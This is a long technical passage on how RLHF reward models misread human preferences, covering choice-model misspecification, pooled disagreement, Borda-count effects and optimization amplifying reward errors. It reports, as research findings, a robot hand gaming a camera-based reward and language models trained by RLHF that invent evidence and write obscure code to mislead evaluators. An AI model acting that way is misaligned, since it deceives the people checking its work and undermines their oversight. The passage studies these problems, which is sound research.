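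A less consistent evaluator would do better here. With $k = 1$, the evaluator picks the worse-looking option 27% of the time when the apparent gap is 1 and almost never when it is 9, so B wins 56% of the comparisons. Because mistakes are more frequent when the gap looks smaller, they carry information about its apparent size that a perfectly consistent evaluator's choices would not.

In an ordinary comparison, a rater who picks one answer produces the same label whether the other answer contained a spelling mistake or would have poisoned someone. The Bradley-Terry model estimates strength of preference from how often an answer wins, which mixes up how much a difference matters with how easy it is to notice. Suppose a rater prefers the correctly spelled answer 95% of the time but notices wrong drug doses so rarely that the answer with the right dose wins only 55% of the time. The fitted reward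 gaps are 2.94 for spelling and 0.20 for the dose. If the gaps add up, the reward model will score a well-spelled answer with the wrong dose above a misspelled answer with the right one.

Even unlimited, error-free comparisons can lack the information needed for a decision. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* with a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that loses 10 half the time. Gambling is better on average if its good outcome is worth 11, but the safe action is better if that outcome is worth 9. A person comparing the outcomes ranks the win first and the loss last in either case, so the comparisons don't show which action to take.

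Developers could instead ask for numerical ratings, which directly record how strong a preference is. But Casper and colleagues report that ratings take more mental effort than comparisons, are often poorly calibrated, and depend on the order in which people see the examples. Some researchers have let people mark the strength of a preference on a slider, which gives more information than a plain comparison but requires a more complicated model of how each person responds.

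### Judging a clip by where it leads

Raters may also be judging something other than what developers think. The standard model assumes that people comparing short clips of a game or a robot choose by the total reward inside each clip. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall but has not yet hit it, so it has lost no reward. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape and loses a little reward. The standard model predicts that raters will prefer the car that is about to crash, although most people would presumably prefer the escape.

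Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, which measures how far the behavior falls short of the best possible behavior. When actions have predictable results,

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{reward in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big],$$

where $V^*$ is the most reward that anyone could still collect from a given situation. The car heading for the wall has high regret because its final situation is so bad. The choice rule is otherwise unchanged, with the difference in regret replacing the difference in total reward.

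The researchers tested the idea with a game in which a van crosses a grid to make a delivery. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move usually lost one or two. They taught people the rules, showed them pairs of three-move clips, and removed the data of those who had misunderstood the task. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Random guessing gives an average loss of 0.69 on preferences held out from the fitting, where lower is better. The total-reward model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. The regret model therefore described people's choices better, but it was far from a complete account of them.

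The researchers then learned rewards from the preferences and checked how well a van would drive if it followed them. With small samples, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the total-reward model did. With about 180 preferences or more, both always did, so using the wrong choice model then did little harm. This result somewhat overstates how well the total-reward model works, because the researchers had collected some of the clips only to help it. Without those clips, it led to worse driving than random moves.

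Under the total-reward model, adding the same constant to the reward for every move changes no prediction about two clips of equal length, so more comparisons of such clips can't determine the constant. Yet the constant can change which plan is best. If the true reward is −1 per move until the van arrives, but the learned reward is +1 per move, the best plan under the learned reward is to never arrive. Knox and colleagues found that the total-reward model performed catastrophically in such tasks unless they added a correction.

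This dispute matters less for chatbots. Knox and colleagues note that the two models make the same predictions when both clips start in the same situation, run to the end of the task and involve no chance events. Two finished answers to one prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends there. But if a rater compares single turns in the middle of a conversation, the choice may depend on where each turn seems to lead, for example when one of them is a clarifying question.

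### Errors that matter and errors that don't

Some mistaken assumptions about choice are harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gives an exact test for which ones are. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from what a person does, such as the routes a driver takes, instead of from comparisons. It faces the same problem because it also needs a model of how values produce behavior. Skalse and Abate suppose that the learner has unlimited data and finds the reward that would produce the observed behavior if the assumed model were true. They call the model robust to an error if this reward is equivalent to the person's true reward, for instance by ranking all policies in the same order.

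Their test depends on which changes to a reward preserve that order. Two such changes are multiplying every reward by a positive number and potential shaping, which gives each situation a score and adds the change in that score to the reward for every step. An error in the choice model is harmless exactly when the person behaves as the assumed model would predict for a reward altered in a way that preserves the order.

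A wrong value for choice sharpness therefore does not change the order in which answers are ranked. A rater whose choices are twice as sharp as developers assume behaves like one with the assumed sharpness and doubled rewards. In RLHF, doubling the reward changes the policy in the same way as halving the KL weight, so training still favors the right answers, but more strongly than developers intended.

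The test also applies to regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people choose by regret but developers assume they choose by reward. For a single step, negative regret equals the true reward plus the change in $V^*$, averaged over the possible next states. This is potential shaping, so a learner that recovers this quantity exactly will rank policies correctly. The unknown constant can still cause errors in tasks that can end early.

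*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that a wide class of models cannot guarantee accurate inference of a person's preferences, even when the error is arbitrarily small. The error may be in the observed behavior, in how much the person discounts the future, or in how the environment responds to actions. The paper concludes that it may be prohibitively difficult to guarantee that inverse reinforcement learning works in real situations.

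Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they begin with a similar negative result. They prove that for any set of demonstrations with continuously varying actions, such as steering angles, a person could differ arbitrarily little from the assumed model and still have a true reward far from the one the learner infers. They construct this person by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions that appear in the data, and real biases are unlikely to match a dataset so closely.

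Under an extra condition, they can limit the damage. Write the reward's adjustable numbers as $\theta$, with $\theta^*$ for the true values and $\hat\theta$ for the learned ones. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{person}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{assumed}})\big],$$

where the divergence measures how far the person's actual behavior is from the assumed model, averaged over the situations the person encounters. A better model of the person therefore guarantees a tighter limit on the error in the reward. The condition, called strong log-concavity, sets the constant $c$. Roughly, it requires that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone switch from chocolate to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it, so it does not always hold.

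They also collected demonstrations from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed near-perfect play inferred the wrong landing location. As the researchers moved the assumed model gradually closer to how people really played, the error in the inferred location fell, and no small error in the model caused a large error in the location.

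The experiment is encouraging, but the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the pad. A chatbot's reward model is a neural network with a huge number of weights, and the guarantee doesn't carry over directly because log-concavity generally fails for such networks. The guarantee also limits only the damage from small errors, and assuming noisy rationality may not be a small error. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and found that treating them as Boltzmann-rational made reward inference much worse. Knowing the type of bias, such as short-sightedness, was often enough, even without knowing its exact strength. That helps developers who can identify the bias, but standard reward modeling includes no step for doing so.

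Freedman and colleagues studied errors in a robot's assumptions about which options a person considered. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she did not notice the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that treats both bags as options she considered will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

The researchers simulated such errors in small grid worlds with patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from one set of options, while the robot assumed the person had chosen from a different set. The researchers sorted the mismatches into five classes and measured how much reward the robot lost as a result. The median loss was zero in every class, so a typical mistake did not change what the robot did. They also proved that the gains and losses from these mistakes average to zero if the person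 would choose the same option from either set and each set is equally likely to be the real one or the assumed one.

One class was much worse than the rest, with an average loss of 2.06 and a maximum of 24.7, while the maximum in two closely related classes was below 2. The extreme losses occurred when the best route was unavailable to the person and the route they chose was the worst of those the robot assumed were available. The robot then inferred that the person wanted long routes with plenty of lava, when the opposite was true. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers assume too many options rather than too few, since this makes the worst class less likely.

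Pairwise comparisons remove much of this problem because developers know which two answers the rater saw. But developers still don't know what the rater noticed in them. If a rater reads only the opening of a long answer, they judge it on that opening, while the reward model receives the whole answer.

### Approval and benefit

Raters' approval also does not always rise and fall with the quality of the answers. Casper and colleagues point out that reward models learn what people approve of, which can differ from what benefits them. For example, researchers wanted a robot hand filmed by one camera to grasp an object, but it learned to move between the camera and the object, where it looked as if it was grasping.

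In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training can produce the same gap in language models. They chose two tasks in which they could independently check whether an answer was correct. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), picked one of two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question. For the programming task, they hired 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per question and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements. They judged answers to 250 questions per task, produced by the model before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them.

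For the reading task, the researchers trained one model on a reward learned from judgements of similar arguments and another on a reward learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to learn a reward, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the evaluators, who had mostly relied on a few simple tests in a pilot study.

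| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the reward from similar arguments, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed between the two answers. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the evaluators had not become lazier. Error rates rose for at least 71% of evaluators in each case, which means the result was not caused by a few gullible people.

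The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and gave more consistent arguments for its wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which its wrong programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for correctness, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem was probably the flawed reward rather than the training procedure.

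The evaluators wanted correct answers, so their values were not the problem. The noisy-rational model failed because the evaluators' errors depended on features that a language model could learn to produce. More judgements under the same conditions would have contained the same errors. More time might help, but Wen and colleagues did not test other time limits. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking summaries missed over half of the critical errors even with unlimited time.

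The experiment used small models with about 7 billion parameters and only two kinds of task, so its percentages may not apply to current chatbots. The programming result is also weaker evidence about learned rewards, because the reward was a stand-in for human judgement. The stand-in was fairly good, since its correlation with the evaluators' judgements was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between evaluators. Wen and colleagues add that developers who spot-check a model's answers may also mistake a more persuasive model for a better one.

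An expert can check whether an answer is correct when rating it, but other benefits appear only later. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for help with a proof. A full solution may please her more at the time than a hint would, even though the hint would prepare her better for an exam the next week. If she rates the answers immediately, a reward model that predicts her choices perfectly will favor the full solution. Developers could ask her again after the exam, but that would be slower and more expensive, and her grade would also depend on everything else she did that week.

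## What happens when one reward is fitted to people who disagree

Developers almost always pool the choices of many raters, drop the names, and fit a single reward function to all of them. Even if every rater has a complete scale of values and makes no systematic errors, different raters may have different scales. The reward model then has to merge them, because it gives each answer only one score. The fitting procedure does this by a particular rule, which developers rarely choose deliberately.

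### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's judgement but that the reward model does not receive. The rater's identity is hidden context when developers pool answers anonymously. So are the day the rater answered, a passing mistake, and the instructions they were following.

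In one of the best-known RLHF datasets, which Anthropic published in 2022, raters were given different instructions for different comparisons. For some, they picked the more helpful and honest answer, and for others, the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained three reward models on this data: one on the helpfulness labels, one on the harmlessness labels, and one on both. They tested each model on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are requests written to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour. Each pair had one safe and one harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher in 52% of the pairs, the harmlessness model in 4%, and the combined model in 25%. On ordinary requests, the harmlessness model scored the more helpful answer higher only about half the time, roughly what guessing would achieve, compared with 68% for the combined model.

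This experiment probably overstates the problem in the original data. In that data, the prompt usually showed which objective applied, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. A reward model could therefore learn to apply a different standard to each kind of prompt. The researchers removed this clue by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite objective. Missing context does less damage when the reward model can infer it from the prompt, but a rater's income or religion is often impossible to infer this way.

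### The fitted reward counts wins

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to such mixed data ranks answers by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that ranks each option by its average rate of winning against the others. If $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons that $a$ wins against $b$, and there are $m$ answers, the Borda count is

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b).$$

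The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward function that can give any answer any score. The proof is short. When the fit is as good as it can be, every answer $a$ satisfies

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c).$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$ in one round against all the others, and the right side is the number $a$ actually gets. If the prediction were too low, raising $r(a)$ would improve the fit, and if it were too high, lowering $r(a)$ would. In the earlier example of the error-prone rater, answer A won 75% of its comparisons with B and 75% with C, for a total of 1.5 wins per round. The fit predicted 68% and 82%, which are both wrong but still add up to 1.5.

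If $r(a) > r(b)$, the model predicts that $a$ does better than $b$ against each of the other answers and wins more than half of the direct comparisons between the two. The predicted total is therefore higher for $a$ than for $b$. Because predicted and actual totals match, the actual total is also higher for $a$.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users come from richer families and gain 1 unit of utility if the chatbot omits this information, because the answer is shorter. The other 20% gain 10 units if the chatbot includes it. If everyone chooses accordingly, users prefer omission in 80% of comparisons, and its fitted reward is higher by $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39. But omission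 has an average utility of only $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$, compared with $0.2 \times 10 = 2.0$ for inclusion.

With only two options, the reward predicts the users' choices perfectly, so a developer checking its accuracy would see nothing wrong. After policy training with a KL weight of 0.05, the chatbot would almost never mention the grant.

A better algorithm can't fix this using the same data. If the information were worth only 2 to each low-income student, inclusion would average 0.4 and omission would be the better policy, yet every comparison would come out the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with an unlimited number of them. Comparisons don't record how strong a rater's preferences are, as the previous section described, and a pooled dataset also doesn't show which people have the strong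 ones.

One might blame majority rule for all of this, but Borda count can go wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with three options:

| Share of users | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The averages are 6 for A, 2.8 for B and 2 for C. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time, so the majority always picks the option with the higher average. But A's win rates add up to 1.2 and B's to 1.3, so the fitted reward ranks B first. B comes out ahead because it beats C so often, which has no bearing on whether B is better than A.

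Borda count amounts to averaging each option's position in people's individual rankings, so someone's favourite gets the same credit whether they like it slightly or badly need it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can favour a compromise that few people care for. In its example, a third of users value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third have the reverse preference. The rest value medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries both average 1.33, and medium ones average 1. But if users choose by the noisy rule with a choice sharpness of 1, medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons with either alternative and get the highest reward.

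Average utility is not obviously the right standard in every case, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and Borda count limits those people's influence. Averaging also requires a common unit for different people's gains. Comparing them seems easy when one person can afford college and another reads a slightly longer answer, but it is much harder when two groups are each deeply offended by what the other wants a chatbot to say about religion. The objection to the fitted reward is therefore strongest where the stakes are clearly unequal.

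### Changing the comparisons changes the winner

The Borda result assumes that people compare all pairs equally often. If they don't, the ranking can change, even with unlimited data. Suppose raters fall into three groups:

| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | A | B | C |
| 30% | B | C | A |
| 40% | C | A | B |

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each rater's own preferences are consistent. For example, 70% of raters might prefer A to B, 60% B to C, and 70% C to A. Social choice theorists call this the Condorcet paradox.

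If developers compare all three pairs equally often, C averages 1.1 wins per round of three comparisons, A averages 1.0 and B averages 0.9. The fitted reward puts C first, about 0.27 above B, and predicts that C beats B 57% of the time, although 60% of raters prefer B. If developers compare only A with B and B with C, the fitted reward puts A 0.85 above B and B 0.41 above C. The model fits both observed pairs exactly but predicts that A beats C 78% of the time, although A loses 70% of those comparisons. Leaving out the third pair therefore moves C from first to last, whereas in the earlier example with one error-prone rater, leaving out a pair distorted a probability but kept the ranking. Neither ranking here is correct, because most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

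A small change in how often developers sample one answer for comparison can also reverse the ranking of two others. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally large groups judging three answers. One group values them at 6, 1 and 4, and the other at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average, 5, against 4.5 for the first and 4 for the third. Training ranks the second answer above the first when the third makes up 2% of the sampled answers, but reverses that order when it makes up 4%, even though nobody's opinion of the first two has changed. The researchers analysed direct preference optimization, but say similar conclusions hold for ordinary RLHF.

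An analysis of 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys estimated how much groups of respondents valued each option, to test how often the Borda ranking of real opinions depends on which options are compared most. For 306 questions (20%), changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the ranking, and for 136 it could alter the winner. In half of those 306 questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling from some options to others was enough to change the ranking.

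For one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The four possible answers ran from "very likely" to "not at all likely". With equal sampling, the Borda winner was the third answer, although it was only the second or third preference of Republicans, Democrats and those who leaned to neither party. The average reward was highest for "not at all likely".

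These are survey answers rather than comparisons of chatbot responses, and the estimated values depend on an assumed model of choice. The rankings never changed for 80% of the questions, so people often disagree in ways that don't affect the order. Still, a developer who samples more answers of one style has no obvious way to know whether doing so affected the result.

### How much average utility can be lost

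Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by a worst-case ratio. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and chooses between answers by the noisy rule with choice sharpness $k$. The distortion of a training method is

$$\text{distortion} = \text{worst case of}\;\; \frac{\text{highest average utility that an allowed policy could reach}}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}}.$$

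The worst case covers all possible populations of users, with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that for some population the policy achieves only half of what was possible.

Noisy choices help here, as they did with a single evaluator, because people with strong preferences choose more reliably than people with weak ones. In the college chatbot example, with gains of 1 for richer students and 10 for poorer ones, omission won 80% of the comparisons when users were perfectly reliable. With $k = 1$, richer students pick omission only 73% of the time, poorer students almost always pick inclusion, and omission wins 58%. With $k = 0.1$, omission wins 47%, and the fitted reward correctly ranks inclusion first. When $k$ times the gap is small, the logistic curve is nearly a straight line, so win rates average in almost the same way as utilities.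 When it is larger, the curve flattens, and information about how strong the preferences are is lost.

Because of this flattening, some loss is unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user gives one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}},$$

which is close to $k/2$ when $k$ is large. They suggest $k \approx 4.6$ as an illustration, meaning that someone picks the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time. The bound is then 2.34.

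In a numerical example of the population used in the proof, 2.3% of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 97.7% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. With $k = 4.6$, any two answers each win half of their comparisons. The difference in value between A and another answer is 100 times as large for a user in the first group as for one in the second, but the first user moves the win rate only about 43 times as much. A's average value is 0.023 and every other answer's is just under 0.010, but the comparison data doesn't distinguish A from the rest.

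If each user gives several comparisons, a sophisticated method might identify the enthusiasts from correlations among each user's choices. The bound still applies to any method, including RLHF, that avoids answers that lose to every alternative.

RLHF's distortion exceeds the unavoidable minimum. Without a KL constraint, it grows at least linearly and at most quadratically in $k$. At $k = 4.6$, it is above 2.34 and at most about 5.5. With the constraint, it can grow exponentially in $k$. A rival method, Nash learning from human feedback, attains the minimum with or without the constraint.

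The constraint makes the worst case worse, even though it seems like a safety measure. Without it, training can move all the way to the answer with the highest reward, so errors in the other answers' scores don't matter. With it, the best answer may be out of reach because the starting model almost never produces it. The result then depends on the relative scores of the remaining answers, which may be inaccurate.

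In a version of their construction with $k = 10$, nearly all users value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while three in 10,000 value only B. Developers sample C about 20,000 times as often as A or B. Because of its few supporters, B wins 3.5 of every 10,000 comparisons with C, while A wins 2.7, so B gets a higher reward than A. Suppose the starting model produces A and B about equally often and hardly ever produces C. Training within a limited KL budget then shifts the policy from A to B, although A has more than 300 times B's average utility. With $k = 4.6$, a similar construction reduces average utility by a factor of about 6.

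Such lopsided sampling is unlikely to happen by accident, and the result describes a possible outcome rather than a typical one. Developers often compare answers drawn from the starting model, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get in that case. They prove that the distortion has no upper limit when the two answers in a pair are not chosen independently. This is relevant to Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by fitting the same Bradley-Terry model to users' votes and deliberately gives new and highly ranked chatbots more comparisons.

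### Why a rater might lie

If fitting a reward amounts to counting votes, raters may be able to gain by voting strategically. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count is known to have this weakness. In the example of the three groups above, C wins when developers compare all pairs equally. This is the worst outcome for the first group, who prefer A to B and B to C. These raters can't make A win, because they already vote for A every time. But if they pretend to prefer B to A, B's total rises from 0.9 to 1.2, which beats C's 1.1. They get their second choice instead of their third by lying about a single pair. This works if more than two thirds of the group do it, since exactly two thirds would tie B with C.

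Strategic voting takes coordination and some knowledge of how others vote. Paid raters who judge thousands of unrelated prompts usually have neither, and they have little reason to care about the outcome. The risk seems greater when a company learns from the public's ratings, since an organized group could agree on how to rate answers about a politician or a product. Another voting rule wouldn't entirely remove the incentive to vote strategically. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any rule for picking one winner from three or more options is open to strategic voting, unless it relies on chance or gives one voter all the power.

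### How much raters disagree

Casper and colleagues collected agreement rates of 63% to 77% from RLHF projects published between 2020 and 2022. Such rates cannot by themselves show that people's values differ, though they are often cited as evidence of it. If all raters share one ranking and each picks the better answer 82% of the time, two raters will agree on about 70% of comparisons. Two raters will also agree 70% of the time if raters never make mistakes, all give the same answer on 40% of the comparisons, and split evenly on the other 60% because their tastes differ. Averaging is sensible in the first case, but in the second it hides a real conflict over most of the dataset.

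Later work has therefore looked more closely at the disputed cases. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) hand-sorted samples of them from two datasets. Raters disagreed about how to format an answer, about matters of taste, and about refusals, including which of two refusals was better. Careless clicking wouldn't produce these patterns. According to the paper, the released version of HelpSteer2, a preference dataset from Nvidia, leaves out samples with high disagreement, so a developer who uses only that version would underestimate how often people disagree.

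Some disagreement comes from who the raters are. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a paper on testing AI for mental health, cites DICES, a dataset of safety judgements in which demographic factors predicted disagreement. In the paper's own study, experts disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies. Better rater training, a common remedy for disagreement, may not help when the raters are already experts.

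In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, instead of choosing the best. In one of their examples, the year of Malaysia's independence can reasonably be given as 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia, which also included Sabah and Sarawak, was formed. Three people judged the responses to each of 107 prompts. For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to a majority.

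That figure alone can't show that people accepted the same responses for shared reasons. The participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if each of them had accepted responses at random at this rate, about 80% of prompts would have met the same test. The participants' written explanations are better evidence, and Chua and colleagues found that many of them reflected coherent local or practical considerations. The study was also small, and its prompts came from topics where background was likely to matter.

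A reward model could handle several acceptable responses by giving them similar scores. Chua and colleagues tested a stricter rule that keeps only the most widely accepted response. This rule kept the third response to each prompt only 14 times, although a majority accepted it for 73 prompts. In RLHF, acceptable responses would be lost mainly during policy training, which turns a slight lead in reward into a strong preference.

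### When disagreement is only noise

Defenders of standard practice can reply that raters are tired, hurried and sometimes confused, and that averaging is the ordinary way to deal with noisy measurements. A theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues supports this reply. It shows that the fitted reward ranks answers by average utility when the variation around each answer's average is independent and has the same distribution for every answer, under a mild condition on the distribution's shape. Random mistakes could plausibly meet these conditions, but disagreement over the Pell Grant could not, because opinions about including it vary much more than opinions about most sentences in a college guide.

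Which case applies is an empirical question. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task or the annotators, and separates systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation. The simplest way to tell systematic from random variation is to ask each person the same question twice. Suppose 80% of answers favour omitting the grant information. If everyone has an 80% chance of choosing omission each time, 64% of people will choose it twice. If 80% of people always choose omission and the rest never do, 80% will choose it twice. The amount by which the observed share exceeds 64% measures how much the probability of choosing omission varies between people, and it is zero when all the disagreement is noise.

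Shirali and colleagues use this idea to estimate how much preferences vary, then use that estimate to correct training. They prove that a broad class of estimators can't recover this variation from anonymous data. Linking two labels from the same person is enough, so developers could measure the variation while keeping raters' names out of the dataset. However, people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make a guess look like a firm preference. To reduce this, researchers can space the questions out, change the wording or swap the order of the answers.

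*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports many inconsistent ratings in existing data. One person in the PRISM dataset rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54. The researchers think the first person had no real preference to report, while the second could reasonably have seen the answer as either balanced or evasive. They examined 44 cases in which someone gave identical content clearly different scores, and judged that 57% reflected no real preference and 32% reflected more than one reasonable view of the answer. These percentages apply only to the inconsistent cases and depend on the researchers' judgment.

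In the PluriHarms dataset, people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. When two prompts meant the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and an equivalent request at 0.

This kind of noise may not cancel out. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the gap in ratings may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing such raters would produce a better reward model. Still, the result is evidence against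 treating inconsistency as random variation around a shared opinion.

Asking raters the same question repeatedly can't show whether they interpret it the same way. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will answer consistently, so a consistency test would classify their disagreement as a real difference in values, even though they might agree if the instructions specified which kind of help to judge. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, or checking statistically whether groups interpret the same question differently. If interpretations differ, developers should fix the instructions before considering a separate reward for each group.

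## How optimization enlarges a small error in the reward

Many of the errors described so far look small in the reward. A preference for a confident tone or a longer answer, for example, may shift win rates by only a few percentage points. But policy training pushes the model toward whatever scores higher. The exact solution to the training objective shows how far a small gap in reward can move the model.

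### The trained policy in closed form

For a single prompt, the policy that maximizes average reward minus the KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This is the exact solution introduced earlier, and $Z$ makes its probabilities sum to one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a short proof that no other policy does as well. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

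$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Now put this expression for the reward into the training objective of any policy $\pi$. The terms with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. Real training only approximates $\pi^*$, because the network has limited capacity and developers stop after a finite number of steps.

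Suppose two answers to a prompt are equally good, one long and one short, and the starting model writes each half the time. If 60% of raters prefer the long one, perhaps because it looks more thorough, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward advantage of $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$. Training multiplies the odds of the long answer by $e^{0.405/\beta} = 1.5^{1/\beta}$. The table also covers a model that starts by writing the long answer 10% of the time.

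| KL weight $\beta$ | Share of long answers, starting from 50% | Share of long answers, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 87% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

At $\beta = 1$ the first model matches the raters. At $\beta = 0.1$ it writes the long answer about 98% of the time, although the raters' preference for long answers has not grown and the long answer is still no better.

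These percentages depend on the scale of the reward, because only the ratio $r/\beta$ enters the formula. If developers halved every reward before training, the 98% at $\beta = 0.1$ would fall to 88%.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the trained model practically ignores minority preferences. In their example, 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other, and a model trained without any penalty always gives the first. They stress that this can happen even with an "oracle" reward, which represents the raters' preferences perfectly. Preference collapse is therefore a separate fault from misspecification, and a better reward model would not remove it.

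The KL penalty prevents total collapse in the two-answer example, but it biases the trained model toward the habits of the starting model. In the last column of the table, a model trained at $\beta = 1$ writes the long answer 14% of the time, although 60% of raters prefer it. Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for the policy's entropy, which rewards variety. The best policy is then proportional to $e^{r}$, so it writes the long answer 60% of the time whatever the starting model did. In practice they restrict the method to responses that resemble natural language. They measured the divergence between the trained model and the preferences that the reward model implies, which is zero when the two match. Compared with standard RLHF, their method reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

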